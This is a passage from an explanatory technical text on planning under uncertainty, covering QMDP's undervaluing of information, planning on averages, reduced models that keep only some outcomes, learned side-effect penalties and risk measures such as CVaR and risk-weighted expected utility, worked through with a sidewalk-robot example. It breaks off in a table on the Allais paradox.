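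Suppose the junction has a board that shows which door is right, and reading it costs 2. The scores are now:

| First action | QMDP score | True expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the safe route | 30 | 30 |
| Enter the passage | 10 | 55 |
| Read the board | 12 | 12 |

The QMDP robot walks past the board without reading it, and its average cost is 55 instead of 12. It plans as if it will know the right door once it is in the passage, whether or not it has read the board, so in its calculation reading only adds 2 to the cost.

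*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives the same reason why QMDP undervalues actions that gain information. QMDP can still choose such actions, although Murphy's *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* (2000) concludes that methods of this kind never do. In a standard puzzle, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. In the version used in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018), opening the safe door earns a reward of 100, opening the other earns nothing, and listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals where the tiger is. The paper concludes that a QMDP agent opens a door at random, but its own formula gives a score of 50 for each door and $100 - 1 = 99$ for listening, so the agent listens.

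The agent does so for the wrong reason, though, because QMDP gives an action no extra credit for the information it reveals. If the agent could also wait, with a penalty of 0.5, waiting would score 99.5 and the agent would choose that instead. It would learn nothing by waiting, so it would wait again at every step and never open a door.

In Arora and colleagues' other example, which is closer to real robotics, a drone must find a car in a grid of nine cells and is rewarded only for flying to the right one. It can first climb to see the whole grid. A drone that already knew where the car was would never climb, so their analysis predicts that planners of this type will skip that step and search blindly.

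QMDP does well when the agent gets the information it needs while doing useful work, as when a robot sees more of a corridor by driving along it. The bridge program GIB, which Murphy calls the best in the world at the time, used a very similar method. It sampled deals consistent with the play so far and solved each one as if all the cards were face up.

### Planning on averages

An even simpler shortcut is to replace an uncertain quantity with its mean and plan as if that value were certain. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s has to stop before an obstacle 12 m ahead. The friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.8 if the road is dry and 0.2 if it is icy, with equal probability. With $g = 9.81$ m/s², the braking distance is

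$$d(\mu) = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

The mean friction is 0.5, which gives a stopping distance of 10.2 m, so the planner predicts that the car will stop with almost 2 m to spare. But the car needs 6.4 m on the dry road and 25.5 m on the icy one, so half the time it hits the obstacle at about 7.3 m/s.

The average of the two real distances is 15.9 m, much more than the distance at average friction. *Jensen's inequality* says that this happens with any convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards:

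$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \ge f(\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Losing some grip lengthens a stop by more than gaining the same amount shortens it, so braking distance is convex in friction, and planning with the mean friction underestimates the average distance. For a concave function, which curves downwards, the value at the mean is at least as large as the average value. The minimum of several costs is a concave function of those costs, so the hindsight inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality.

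Calculating the average stopping distance correctly would reveal the danger here, but not in every case. If the obstacle were 17 m away, an average of 15.9 m would suggest that the car could stop safely, but it would still hit the obstacle half the time.

There is an important class of problems in which planning on the mean does no harm. Suppose a boat is $x$ metres from the centre of a channel, steering moves it by $u$, and a gust moves it by a random amount $w$ with mean zero. If the cost is the square of its final distance from the centre, the expected cost is

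$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x+u+w)^2\big] = (x+u)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(w).$$

The variance of the gusts adds the same amount to the expected cost whatever the boat does, so the best choice is $u=-x$ with or without gusts in the model. A planner that ignores the gusts underestimates the cost but steers correctly. Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence*. It also holds over many steps if the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, and the random disturbances are added to the motion.

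The braking example breaks these conditions because friction multiplies the effect of the brakes. A cost function that jumps at a threshold breaks them too. Suppose each gust pushes the boat 3 m to the left or right, with equal probability, and rocks cover everything more than 2 m to the right of centre. A planner that assumes the mean gust, which is zero, aims for the centre and hits the rocks half the time. If it aimed 2 m to the left, the boat would end up either 1 m to the right of centre or 5 m to the left, and would miss the rocks either way.

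### Simplifications with guaranteed bounds

An optimistic score is much safer to use if the agent treats it as a lower bound on the cost and also calculates an upper bound. The cost of any plan the agent could carry out is an upper bound, even if the plan ignores all observations. At the junction, the upper bounds are 30 for the safe route, 55 for the passage, and 32 for reading the board. The last figure is the cost of reading the board and then taking the safe route regardless of what it shows.

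The agent can discard an action whose lower bound is higher than another action's upper bound. Here the lowest upper bound is 30, while the passage and the board have lower bounds of 10 and 12. The robot can't discard either, so it has to calculate further before choosing. If the right door cost 35 instead of 10, those lower bounds would be 35 and 37, and the robot could take the safe route without solving the full problem.

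A planner can also raise the lower bound by adding a penalty for using foresight. *Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for agents that cannot see the whole state. The penalty must average zero for any policy that doesn't use foresight, so it leaves the expected cost of such policies unchanged. In the passage, adding 20 to the cost of the right door and subtracting 20 from the cost of the wrong one makes the doors cost 30 and 80, which raises the hindsight score from 10 to 30. With a penalty of 45, both doors cost 55 and the score is exact. But finding the ideal penalty takes about as much knowledge as solving the original problem.

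Another approach simplifies only where little is at stake. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, start from the fact that ignoring observations greatly reduces the work. With four actions and ten possible observations, an agent can have about 100 million different histories after five steps, but only 1,024 if it ignores what it observes. Jensen's inequality, applied to beliefs, shows that ignoring observations can't improve the expected result. Their method therefore ignores them only where this lowers the expected reward by no more than a chosen fraction $\kappa$. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the total loss over $d$ steps is at most

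$$\kappa\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The guarantee can be loose. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a long horizon, a tolerance of 1 percent per decision guarantees only that the loss is at most a fifth of the largest total reward the agent could collect. In simulations with limited planning time, a planner based on the method did better than its competitors on several standard problems.

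These bounds concern averages, but similar ones exist for risk measures that focus on bad outcomes. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Simplified Risk-aware Decision Making with Belief-dependent Rewards in Partially Observable Domains*, derived bounds for *value at risk*, the cost that only a given share of cases exceed. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, did the same for *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst given share of cases. Their planner evaluates actions in a simplified model, estimates from samples how far that model differs from the full one, and widens the bounds to allow for the difference. It discards an action only when the bounds show that another is better. In their experiments, this saved a lot of computing and hardly affected decision quality. Because the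 planner works from samples, its bounds hold with a chosen high probability, not with certainty.

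## Keeping the full model only where harm is near

A reduced model can still include a limited number of unlikely outcomes in each run, or include them only where the agent might soon reach a dangerous state. Both methods are meant to keep most of the speed of a determinization while modelling the known risks.

### Primary and exceptional outcomes

Pineda and Zilberstein divide each action's outcomes into *primary* and *exceptional* ones. In their reduced models, primary outcomes can happen any number of times, but a run can include at most $k$ exceptional outcomes, or exceptions. The most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan is the simplest case, with one primary outcome per action and $k=0$.

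A counter enforces the limit. Each state of the reduced model is a pair $(s,j)$, where $s$ is a state of the full model and $j$ is the number of exceptions that can still happen. The agent starts with $j=k$, and the transition rule is

$$T'\big((s,j),a,(s',j')\big)=\begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } j>0,\ s' \text{ is primary and } j'=j,\\ T(s,a,s') & \text{if } j>0,\ s' \text{ is exceptional and } j'=j-1,\\ T(s,a,s')/P(s,a) & \text{if } j=0,\ s' \text{ is primary and } j'=0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

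where $P(s,a)$ is the total probability of the primary outcomes. While the counter is above zero, every outcome has its true probability, and each exception lowers the counter by one. At zero only primary outcomes remain, and the division by $P(s,a)$ makes their probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the sidewalk robot's safe arrival is the primary outcome and a slide is an exception. With $k=0$, the model omits the slide and the planner selects high speed. With $k=1$, the planner gets the correct scores of 20 and 16 and selects low speed, and its plan covers what to do in the street.

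The saving comes from ignoring combinations of more than $k$ exceptions. A trip of twenty actions, each with two possible outcomes, can unfold in about a million ways. A planner with one primary outcome per action has to consider only 21 of them with $k=1$, 211 with $k=2$, and 1,351 with $k=3$.

The agent can also replan without stopping. When the counter reaches zero, the current plan still has an action ready. While carrying out that action, the agent computes a new plan that covers every state the action may lead to, including those reached through another exception. If the computation finishes before the action does, the agent continues without a pause, which is important for a robot in traffic.

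On the racetrack with three alternative finish lines, Pineda and Zilberstein measured what each extra exception costs in planning time. These are the ranges over the three finish lines for models with one primary outcome per action:

| Exceptions allowed, $k$ | Average cost above optimal | Planning time, as a share of the full model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19–35% | under 0.02% |
| 1 | 2–4% | 0.3–2% |
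| 2 | 1–1.5% | 7–25% |
| 3 | 0.4–0.8% | 48–119% |

Allowing for one exception removes most of the loss and takes at most a fiftieth of the full model's planning time. Allowing for three can take longer than solving the full model, because a reduced model that allows $k$ exceptions may contain $k+1$ copies of each state, one for each value of the exception counter. Giving some actions a second primary outcome helped less. With $k=1$, it lowered the excess cost to 2 to 3 percent, but planning took 1.1 to 4.6 times as long.

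A small $k$ helps most when planning time is short. In a version of the experiment with a fixed planning time before each action, the model with one primary outcome and $k=1$ did best whenever that time was 200 milliseconds or less. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per action to do about as well.

When mistakes are fatal, a larger $k$ can be worth the extra planning time. On the puzzle with exploding blocks, the planner succeeded in 214 of 500 attempts with $k=1$ and in 252 with $k=3$, compared with 187 for the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan.

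A model that allows at most $k$ exceptions can still omit a known risk if the harm requires more than $k$. Suppose a car with one spare tyre can take a rough road that costs 10 or a smooth one that costs 14. The rough road has two stretches, each with a 0.3 probability of a flat. The first flat adds almost nothing, but a second strands the car and adds 100, so the rough road's expected cost is $10 + 0.09 \times 100 = 19$. With $k=1$, the model contains no run with two flats, so the planner estimates the rough road's cost at 10 and chooses it. The planner resets the counter after the first flat, and the model then includes the risk of a second, but the car is already on the rough road.

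### RFF and the chance of leaving the plan

Robust FF (RFF), which Teichteil-Königsbuch, Kuter and Infantes published in 2010, limits the probability of a surprise instead of the number of surprises. It starts with a plan from a determinized model and estimates how likely the agent is to reach a state that the plan does not cover. As long as that probability is above a chosen limit, RFF keeps picking some of the uncovered states, using FF to plan paths from them to the goal or back to a covered state, and adding those paths to the plan.

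Suppose RFF's first plan for the sidewalk robot is to drive fast, with a 0.10 chance of leaving the plan. With a limit of 0.2, which Pineda and Zilberstein used in their tests, RFF accepts the plan, and the robot has no instructions for the street. With a limit of 0.05, RFF adds a recovery plan. But by their description, RFF only adds plans for new states, so the robot would still drive fast and end up in the street just as often.

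RFF also depends on the determinization it starts from. In the same tests it succeeded in 187 of 500 attempts at the exploding blocks, no more than FF-Replan. It failed almost every attempt at the air travel problems, where the most likely outcomes never lead to the goal.

Neither method distinguishes a harmless surprise from a harmful one. A wheel slipping in an empty car park lowers Pineda and Zilberstein's counter as much as a slide into traffic does, and RFF's limit also treats the two alike.

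### Adding detail just before the danger

*Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy, 2018) proposed using different amounts of detail in different parts of one model. A robot may need only a simple model to cross an open hall and the full one in a narrow corridor. The planner has a *portfolio* of rules for choosing which outcomes to keep, and a *model selector* picks one rule for each action in each state. The simplest useful version is the *0/1 reduced model*, which keeps either one outcome of an action or all of them.

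The best selector is hard to find. Even for a 0/1 model, the worst-case time grows with the number of actions multiplied by the square of the number of states, so the search can take longer than solving the reduced model itself. A year later, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed a shortcut based on danger. They were concerned with states in which it is unsafe to stop and replan, such as the middle of an intersection. For a reduced model $M'$, they define its *negative side effects* as

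$$\text{NSE}(M') = \{\, s' : T(s,a,s')>0,\ D(s') \text{ is true},\ s' \notin \theta'(s,a) \,\},$$

where $D(s')$ is true if people have marked $s'$ as unsafe for replanning, and $\theta'(s,a)$ is the set of outcomes that the reduced model keeps for action $a$ in state $s$. In other words, the agent can really end up in the unsafe state, but the model omits that possibility. The method works as follows:

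1. People list the features that make a state unsafe for replanning.
2. The program takes random walks of limited length through the full problem, and builds a small sample problem from each.
3. It solves the samples and estimates from them how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state.
4. Where that probability is at least 0.25, the reduced model keeps every outcome of every action. Elsewhere it keeps only the most likely one.

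The extra detail has to go into the states *before* the danger. Suppose the sidewalk robot's model describes the street in full but gives "go fast" on the sidewalk only one outcome, safe arrival. No action in the model then leads to the street, so the planner scores the two speeds at 10 and 14, picks the fast one and never works out what to do after a slide. If the model instead keeps both outcomes on the sidewalk and only one in the street, the scores are 20 and 16. The robot then goes slowly and has a recovery ready if it slides anyway.

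Saisubramanian and colleagues had also proposed leaving the outcomes out and correcting the costs. The adjusted cost of an action is

$$C'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{s' \in \theta'(s,a)} T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s'),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the action's true expected total and $T'$ gives the rescaled probabilities in the reduced model. For the sidewalk robot, the safe arrival has no remaining cost, so the adjusted costs are 20 and 16, and even a one-outcome planner picks the slow trip. Exact adjustment requires the solution to the full problem, so they learned approximate costs from small samples. The method can correct the choice of speed, but it still leaves the robot without a plan for the street.

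### Results on charging, racing and sailing

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared the 0/1 model with a model that keeps the most likely outcome and with one that greedily selects two outcomes per action. They used thirty samples to estimate the danger and averaged their results over 100 simulated trials.

The first set of problems involves an electric car that can buy power from the grid or sell it back while its owner is at work. The owner may leave earlier than expected, and the danger is that the car can no longer reach the required charge in time. The researchers took the charging schedules from four months of records at an American university campus and tested four versions of the rewards on 25 representative cases. They also used six racetrack problems, with walls and potholes as dangers, and six sailing problems in which the wind changes randomly.

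The table shows their average results for each domain. An unsafe replan means the agent reached an unsafe state with no action ready. The researchers compared costs with the optimal cost, and planning times with the time needed to solve the full model.

| Domain | Model | Unsafe replans | Cost above optimal | Planning time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car charging | One outcome | 16.0 | 34% | 40% |
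| | Two outcomes | 8.5 | 35% | 25% |
| | 0/1 | 0 | 8% | 30% |
| Racetrack | One outcome | 23.6 | 33% | 99% |
| | Two outcomes | 7.0 | 17% | 80% |
| | 0/1 | 6.1 | 7% | 97% |
| Sailing | One outcome | 38.0 | 68% | 91% |
| | Two outcomes | 20.4 | 34% | 67% |
| | 0/1 | 4.1 | 4% | 86% |

The 0/1 model had fewer unsafe replans and a lower cost than the one-outcome model in all sixteen comparisons, and usually saved only slightly less time. Its advantage over the two-outcome model was less consistent. On one racetrack the two-outcome model had 11.6 unsafe replans, compared with 17.0 for the 0/1 model, and on another it had none, compared with 0.2. On a third, the two-outcome model's cost was 6.4 percent above optimal, compared with 8.3 percent for the 0/1 model. The two-outcome model also saved slightly more time on four of the sixteen problems.

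Still, using two outcomes everywhere does not reliably make an agent safer. On one sailing problem, planning with the two-outcome model led to 33.2 unsafe replans, more than three times as many as with the one-outcome model, while the 0/1 model led to 1.1.

The count of unsafe replans is a narrow measure of safety, because it leaves out dangerous states that the agent planned for. A robot that slid into the street on every trip would score zero if it always had a recovery planned. The slides would show up in the cost figures only if the costs included the damage. Some of the dangers in the experiments are also mild. In the sailing problems, the features that mark a state as unsafe include moving away from the goal.

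### The threshold and the random walks

The published threshold of 0.25 would fail for the sidewalk robot. In the robot's three-state model, the chance of reaching the street is at most 0.10, so the 0/1 model would keep only the safe arrival and the robot would drive fast. A longer trip would only partly fix this. If each step at high speed has a 0.10 probability of a slide, the chance of at least one slide in the next three steps is $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$, so the model would ignore slides only in the last two steps.

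Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that users can change the threshold. A sensible value depends on how bad the harm is, since a 2 percent chance of a scratched wheel deserves less attention than a 2 percent chance of hitting someone. But a lower threshold requires more sampling. If each sample has a 2 percent chance of containing a particular danger, thirty samples miss it about 55 percent of the time, and it takes about 150 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

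Random walks can also be a poor guide to where a purposeful agent will go. Suppose a hazard lies at the end of a ten-step corridor, and only one of the two moves available at each step leads onward. A ten-step random walk reaches the hazard about once in a thousand tries, and a nine-step walk never reaches it. But an agent whose goal lies beyond the corridor goes straight to the hazard.

*TAMPURA*, a planner for robots that handle objects under uncertainty, uses a fast planner to decide where to explore. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) explains that the fast planner's determinized plans do not account for risk, but they show which situations matter to the task. TAMPURA explores those situations, estimates the probabilities of their outcomes, and solves a small MDP that includes those probabilities. This focuses effort on situations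 the robot is likely to reach, but a safer route that the fast planner never proposes could go unexamined.

### Keeping track of the missing probability

The reduced models above rescale the probabilities of the outcomes they keep. When the sidewalk robot's model keeps only one outcome, rescaling raises the modelled chance of a safe fast trip from 0.90 to 1 and removes any sign that 0.10 is missing. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2023) instead keeps only some states and observations without rescaling, so the probabilities may add up to less than 1. It then uses this simplified problem to calculate guaranteed bounds on the optimal value of the full problem.

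A simple version of this idea works for the sidewalk robot. If no omitted outcome can add more than 100, a fast trip has an expected cost between 10 and $10 + 0.10 \times 100 = 20$, and a slow one between 14 and $14 + 0.02 \times 100 = 16$. A robot that compares the upper limits chooses the slow trip, even though its planner doesn't model the street. It needs to know the probability of the omitted outcomes at each speed and a limit on how much they can add, and it would still have to replan after a slide.

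*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) extends this kind of simplification to agents with an ambiguity set. Suppose the designers believe the probability of a safe fast trip is between 0.85 and 0.95. A model that drops the slide should keep that range for the safe trip. If it required the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, it would exclude every model the designers consider possible. The paper therefore builds its simplified set by deleting the omitted outcomes from each acceptable full model, then plans for the worst case in that set.

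### Learning which states are dangerous

The 0/1 model adds no detail around a hazard that nobody listed. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein hoped agents could learn the dangerous features from samples or human demonstrations. Later research has made progress on a related problem, in which the agent knows where its actions lead but doesn't know that some of the results are harmful.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that pushes a box across a rug because its model doesn't include the dirt it leaves behind. The robot collects feedback about some of its actions and trains a *random forest*, a predictor that combines many decision trees, to estimate the penalty for actions in other states. It then looks for the least harmful policy among those whose task performance is close enough to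 the best possible. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the fastest one that avoids the rug takes 26, the user has to accept a 6-minute delay to keep the rug clean.

In simulated box-pushing and driving tasks, the robot learned from the fewest examples when a person watched it and corrected its mistakes, but this requires constant supervision. Asking a person to approve or reject randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the harm after 500 questions, provided the person rejected mild harms as well as severe ones. Demonstrations were less reliable because they don't cover states that the demonstrator never visits. The robot could also learn by exploring, although the researchers recommend using a simulator where real exploration would be risky. They excluded safety-critical harms from the study.

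*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) aims to make better use of a person's time by letting the robot choose both what to ask about and what kind of answer to request. The robot groups states with similar features and asks more questions about the groups where recent answers differed most from its predictions. It chooses a type of feedback by considering how informative it has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to provide it. In four simulated domains, this method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less. In a navigation problem where some damage to grass was unavoidable, avoiding harm raised the average cost of reaching the goal from 36.1, for a robot that ignored the damage, to 49.2. The feedback was simulated or came from existing recordings of people playing a game, and the method assumes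 that every answer is immediate and correct.

In both studies, the robot uses the learned penalties to find a less harmful policy, not to decide where its model needs more outcomes. *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning* (2020) comes closer to addressing the second question. Its robots manipulate rope, whose exact motion is slow to compute. They plan with a simplified description of the rope and learn where predictions from that description are reliable.

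People also still choose the features from which the robots learn about harm. In the navigation problem, these are the type of surface and whether there is a puddle. A robot can learn from them that driving over wet grass is worse than driving over dry grass. If one lawn has newly planted seed and the features don't include this, the robot can't learn to avoid that lawn in particular, however many questions it asks.

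## Judging a plan by its bad outcomes as well as its average

A planner that keeps every outcome with its correct probability still needs a rule for comparing one spread of costs with another. As long as a slide added 100 to the cost of a trip, expected cost was enough to make the sidewalk robot drive slowly. Suppose a slide adds only 40. A fast trip then costs 10 nine times in ten and 50 otherwise, while a slow trip costs 14 on 98 trips in a hundred and 54 on the other two:

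$$\text{fast: } 0.90 \times 10 + 0.10 \times 50 = 14, \qquad \text{slow: } 0.98 \times 14 + 0.02 \times 54 = 14.8.$$

High speed now has a lower expected cost, by 0.8 per trip, but causes five times as many slides. With a different risk measure, the robot may not choose high speed.

### Risk measures for a single decision

Write $Z$ for the uncertain cost of an action. The *mean-variance* measure adds a penalty for spread,

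$$\mathbb{E}[Z] + \lambda \operatorname{Var}(Z),$$

where the designer chooses $\lambda$. The variance is 144 for a fast trip and about 31 for a slow one, so any $\lambda$ above roughly 0.007 makes the robot drive slowly. Variance counts cheap surprises as well as expensive ones. Wang and Chapman think that may be acceptable for a car's distance from its intended path, but not for flood levels, because water below the average does little harm.

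*Entropic risk* makes large costs count out of proportion by averaging their exponentials:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

For small $\beta$, the entropic risk is close to the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. *RAPTOR* (Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2021) plans with this approximation because the exact exponential can overflow. The entropic risk can also be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing plans. Suppose an agent repeats an action until it succeeds, with an even chance each time, and can choose a method that costs 1 per try or one that costs 2. The first is clearly better, but with $\beta = \ln 2$ both have infinite entropic risk. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2012) uses a similar example to show that a planner may be unable to rank two plans even though both are certain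 to reach the goal.

*Value at risk* at level $\alpha$ is the smallest cost that the agent exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

Exactly 10 percent of fast trips cost more than 10, so the value at risk of a fast trip at the 10 percent level is 10, and the slide doesn't affect it. At the 9 percent level, the value at risk rises to 50.

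*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages over the worst share of cases. Among the worst ten of a hundred slow trips, two cost 54 and eight cost 14, which gives an average of 22. All of the worst ten fast trips cost 50. A formula that works for any distribution is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_s \Big\{ s + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - s,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The value at risk is always a minimising $s$, so the slow trip scores $14 + (0.02 \times 40)/0.10 = 22$. The common description of CVaR as the average of the costs above the value at risk is only reliable when the distribution has no jump at that point. For the slow trip, that average is 54 instead of 22.

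The last measure is the *worst case*, the highest cost that has any chance of happening. The table compares all of these on the two speeds:

| Rule | Fast | Slow | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 14 | 14.8 | fast |
| Mean-variance, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 15.4 | 15.1 | slow |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.02$ | 15.8 | 15.2 | slow |
| Value at risk, 10 percent | 10 | 14 | fast |
| CVaR, 10 percent | 50 | 22 | slow |
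| Worst case | 50 | 54 | fast |

A robot that follows the most pessimistic rule, judging each plan only by its worst case, drives fast because the rule ignores any reduction in the chance of a slide, as does a model in which every trip ends in one. If a designer keeps making CVaR or entropic risk more cautious, the robot will therefore eventually choose the fast trip. CVaR equals the mean when the share is 100 percent and approaches the worst case as the share approaches zero, and it favours the slow trip only for shares between about 2.2 and 80 percent. Entropic risk behaves the same way, favouring the slow trip only for $\beta$ between about 0.013 and 0.40.

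Worst-case planning can also stop an agent from doing anything. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a self-driving car with the goal of never crashing would never leave the garage. If keeping the sidewalk robot in its depot cost 45 in lost business, the worst-case rule would keep it there, because the worst trip costs 50, even though an average trip costs about 14. The approach works better where engineers can firmly bound what may go wrong, and Wang and Chapman credit it with tremendous success in aerospace.

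### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* is an upper limit on the probability of a named bad event. The agent minimises expected cost among the actions that respect the limit:

$$\min_a\ \mathbb{E}[Z_a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{slide} \mid a) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit rules out the fast trip, which has a 0.10 probability of a slide, so the robot drives slowly. Nobody has to assign a numerical penalty to the slide, which is attractive when the event is an injury.

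The limit does not depend on how bad the event is. It forces the robot to drive slowly even if a slide adds only 4 to the loss, when the fast trip's average loss would be 3.68 lower. It would also allow the slow trip if a slide added four million. Majumdar and Pavone therefore recommend chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where the size of the loss varies. The result also depends heavily on $\delta$. At 0.10 both speeds pass and the robot drives fast, while at 0.01 neither passes and the robot is not permitted to make the trip.

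A chance constraint on the probability that a cost $Z$ exceeds a threshold $c$ is equivalent to an upper bound on value at risk, since $P(Z > c) \le \alpha$ holds exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le c$.

### Six axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone wanted a principled way to choose among risk measures, and borrowed one from finance. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot may cost. The risk measure sets the size of the deposit, and they argue that a sensible one satisfies six axioms:

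- *Monotonicity*: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- *Translation invariance*: a fixed extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that charge.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- *Subadditivity*: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- *Comonotone additivity*: if the two robots' costs rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum.
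- *Law invariance*: tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit, whichever events cause the costs.

Mean-variance fails monotonicity. In their example, four disturbances are equally likely, and one controller incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in them. Another incurs 2, 2, 3 and 4, so it is never cheaper and sometimes dearer. With $\lambda = 1$, however, the better controller scores 3.75 and the worse one 3.44. The worse controller wins because raising its lowest cost narrowed the spread. (They credit mean-variance with law invariance alone, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since a fixed charge raises the mean and leaves the variance unchanged.)

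Value at risk fails subadditivity, meaning that the risk of a combination can exceed the sum of the separate risks. Take two sidewalk robots that drive fast and each have an independent 10 percent chance of sliding. At the 10 percent level, each needs a deposit of 10, but the pair needs 60, three times the sum, because the chance that at least one slides is 19 percent. CVaR gives 50 for each robot and 64 for the pair, which is less than 100 because the two seldom slide together. In Majumdar and Pavone's own, more extreme example against value at risk, one option costs at most 3 and the other has a 20 percent chance of costing ten billion. At the 30 percent level, the second option's value at risk is lower by 0.01, because the measure ignores how large the costs are in the worst 30 percent of cases.

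The case against entropic risk is weaker. Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity, so switching from euros to cents can change the robot's choice, but only if the designer forgets to rescale $\beta$. The axiom is also open to doubt, because to a company close to bankruptcy, a loss twice as large may be much more than twice as bad.

CVaR, expected cost and the worst case all satisfy the six axioms but can lead to different choices of speed for the sidewalk robot, so the axioms alone cannot determine how fast it should go. A theorem from finance shows that every measure satisfying the axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For instance, giving half the weight to expected cost and half to the average cost in the worst 10 percent of cases scores the fast trip at 32 and the slow one at 18.4. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the weights from how people judge risks in the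 same setting. They also doubt that subadditivity suits low-level control, where a humanoid robot cannot separate keeping its torso upright from directing its gaze.

### Putting caution into the utilities

Many economists and philosophers would say that the agent needs no risk measure beyond an average, provided it averages the right quantity. In *expected utility theory*, which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from axioms in 1944, each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good it is, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest average utility. This rule is appealing because, as *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) emphasises, it can be proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy five basic axioms ranks gambles by expected utility for some set of utilities.

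The *independence* axiom causes the trouble. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) explains it with a driver who prefers route X to route Y from a certain junction. To reach the junction, the driver must cross a bridge that may be closed, in which case the only alternative is a long detour. Independence requires the driver to prefer "cross if possible, then take X" to "cross if possible, then take Y", because the detour is the same in both plans and so should not affect the choice.

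This theory represents aversion to risk through the shape of the utility function. If each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before, the agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Liu and Koenig compare a sure \$4.5 million with an even chance of \$10 million or nothing. The gamble pays \$500,000 more on average, but with their utility function its expected utility is −0.525, compared with −0.260 for the sure sum, so the agent takes the sure sum.

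For an agent that minimises costs, the equivalent is a penalty that grows faster than the cost. An exponential penalty ranks actions exactly as entropic risk does, so the robot that drives slowly in the entropic row of the table already maximises expected utility. A simpler remedy is to reconsider the cost of 40 assigned to a slide. A company that wants the slow trip may believe that a slide costs more than 50, the threshold above which expected cost favours low speed. If so, it should raise the cost and keep minimising the average.

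### Weighting the worst cases directly

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, objects that this runs two kinds of caution together. Alice would rather have \$50 than an even chance of \$100 because she needs exactly \$50 for a bus ticket. Bob makes the same choice, but every dollar is worth the same to him, and he just wants to be sure of ending up with something. Expected utility theory has to describe Bob as if extra dollars meant less to him. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* gives his attitude a place of its own. For a gamble that yields a worse outcome $x_1$ or, with probability $p$, a better outcome $x_2$, it is

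$$u(x_1) + r(p)\,\big[u(x_2) - u(x_1)\big].$$

The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a *risk function* $r$ of its probability. The function never decreases as the probability rises, and runs from $r(0)=0$ to $r(1)=1$. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, Bob values the coin flip at \$25. With more than two outcomes, the agent orders them from worst to best and weights each successive improvement by $r$ of the probability of an outcome at least that good. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) explains the formula with a coin flip that loses 100 or wins 200. Its expected value is 50, but its risk-weighted value is −25, so a cautious agent turns it down.

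If utility is the negative of cost and $r(p) = p^2$, the sidewalk robot scores the fast trip at $-50 + 0.9^2 \times 40 = -17.6$ and the slow one at $-54 + 0.98^2 \times 40 \approx -15.6$. It therefore drives slowly, even though the 40 has not changed.

We can't tell from the robot's single choice which theory is right, because a larger penalty for slides would explain it equally well. The evidence comes from combinations of choices, and the economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known one. People choose between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4. The last two columns score each gamble using illustrative utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, and $r(p)=p^2$.

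| Gamble | Chance of \$0 | Chance of \$1 million | Chance of \$5 million | Expected utility | Risk-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 90% | 0 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.020 |
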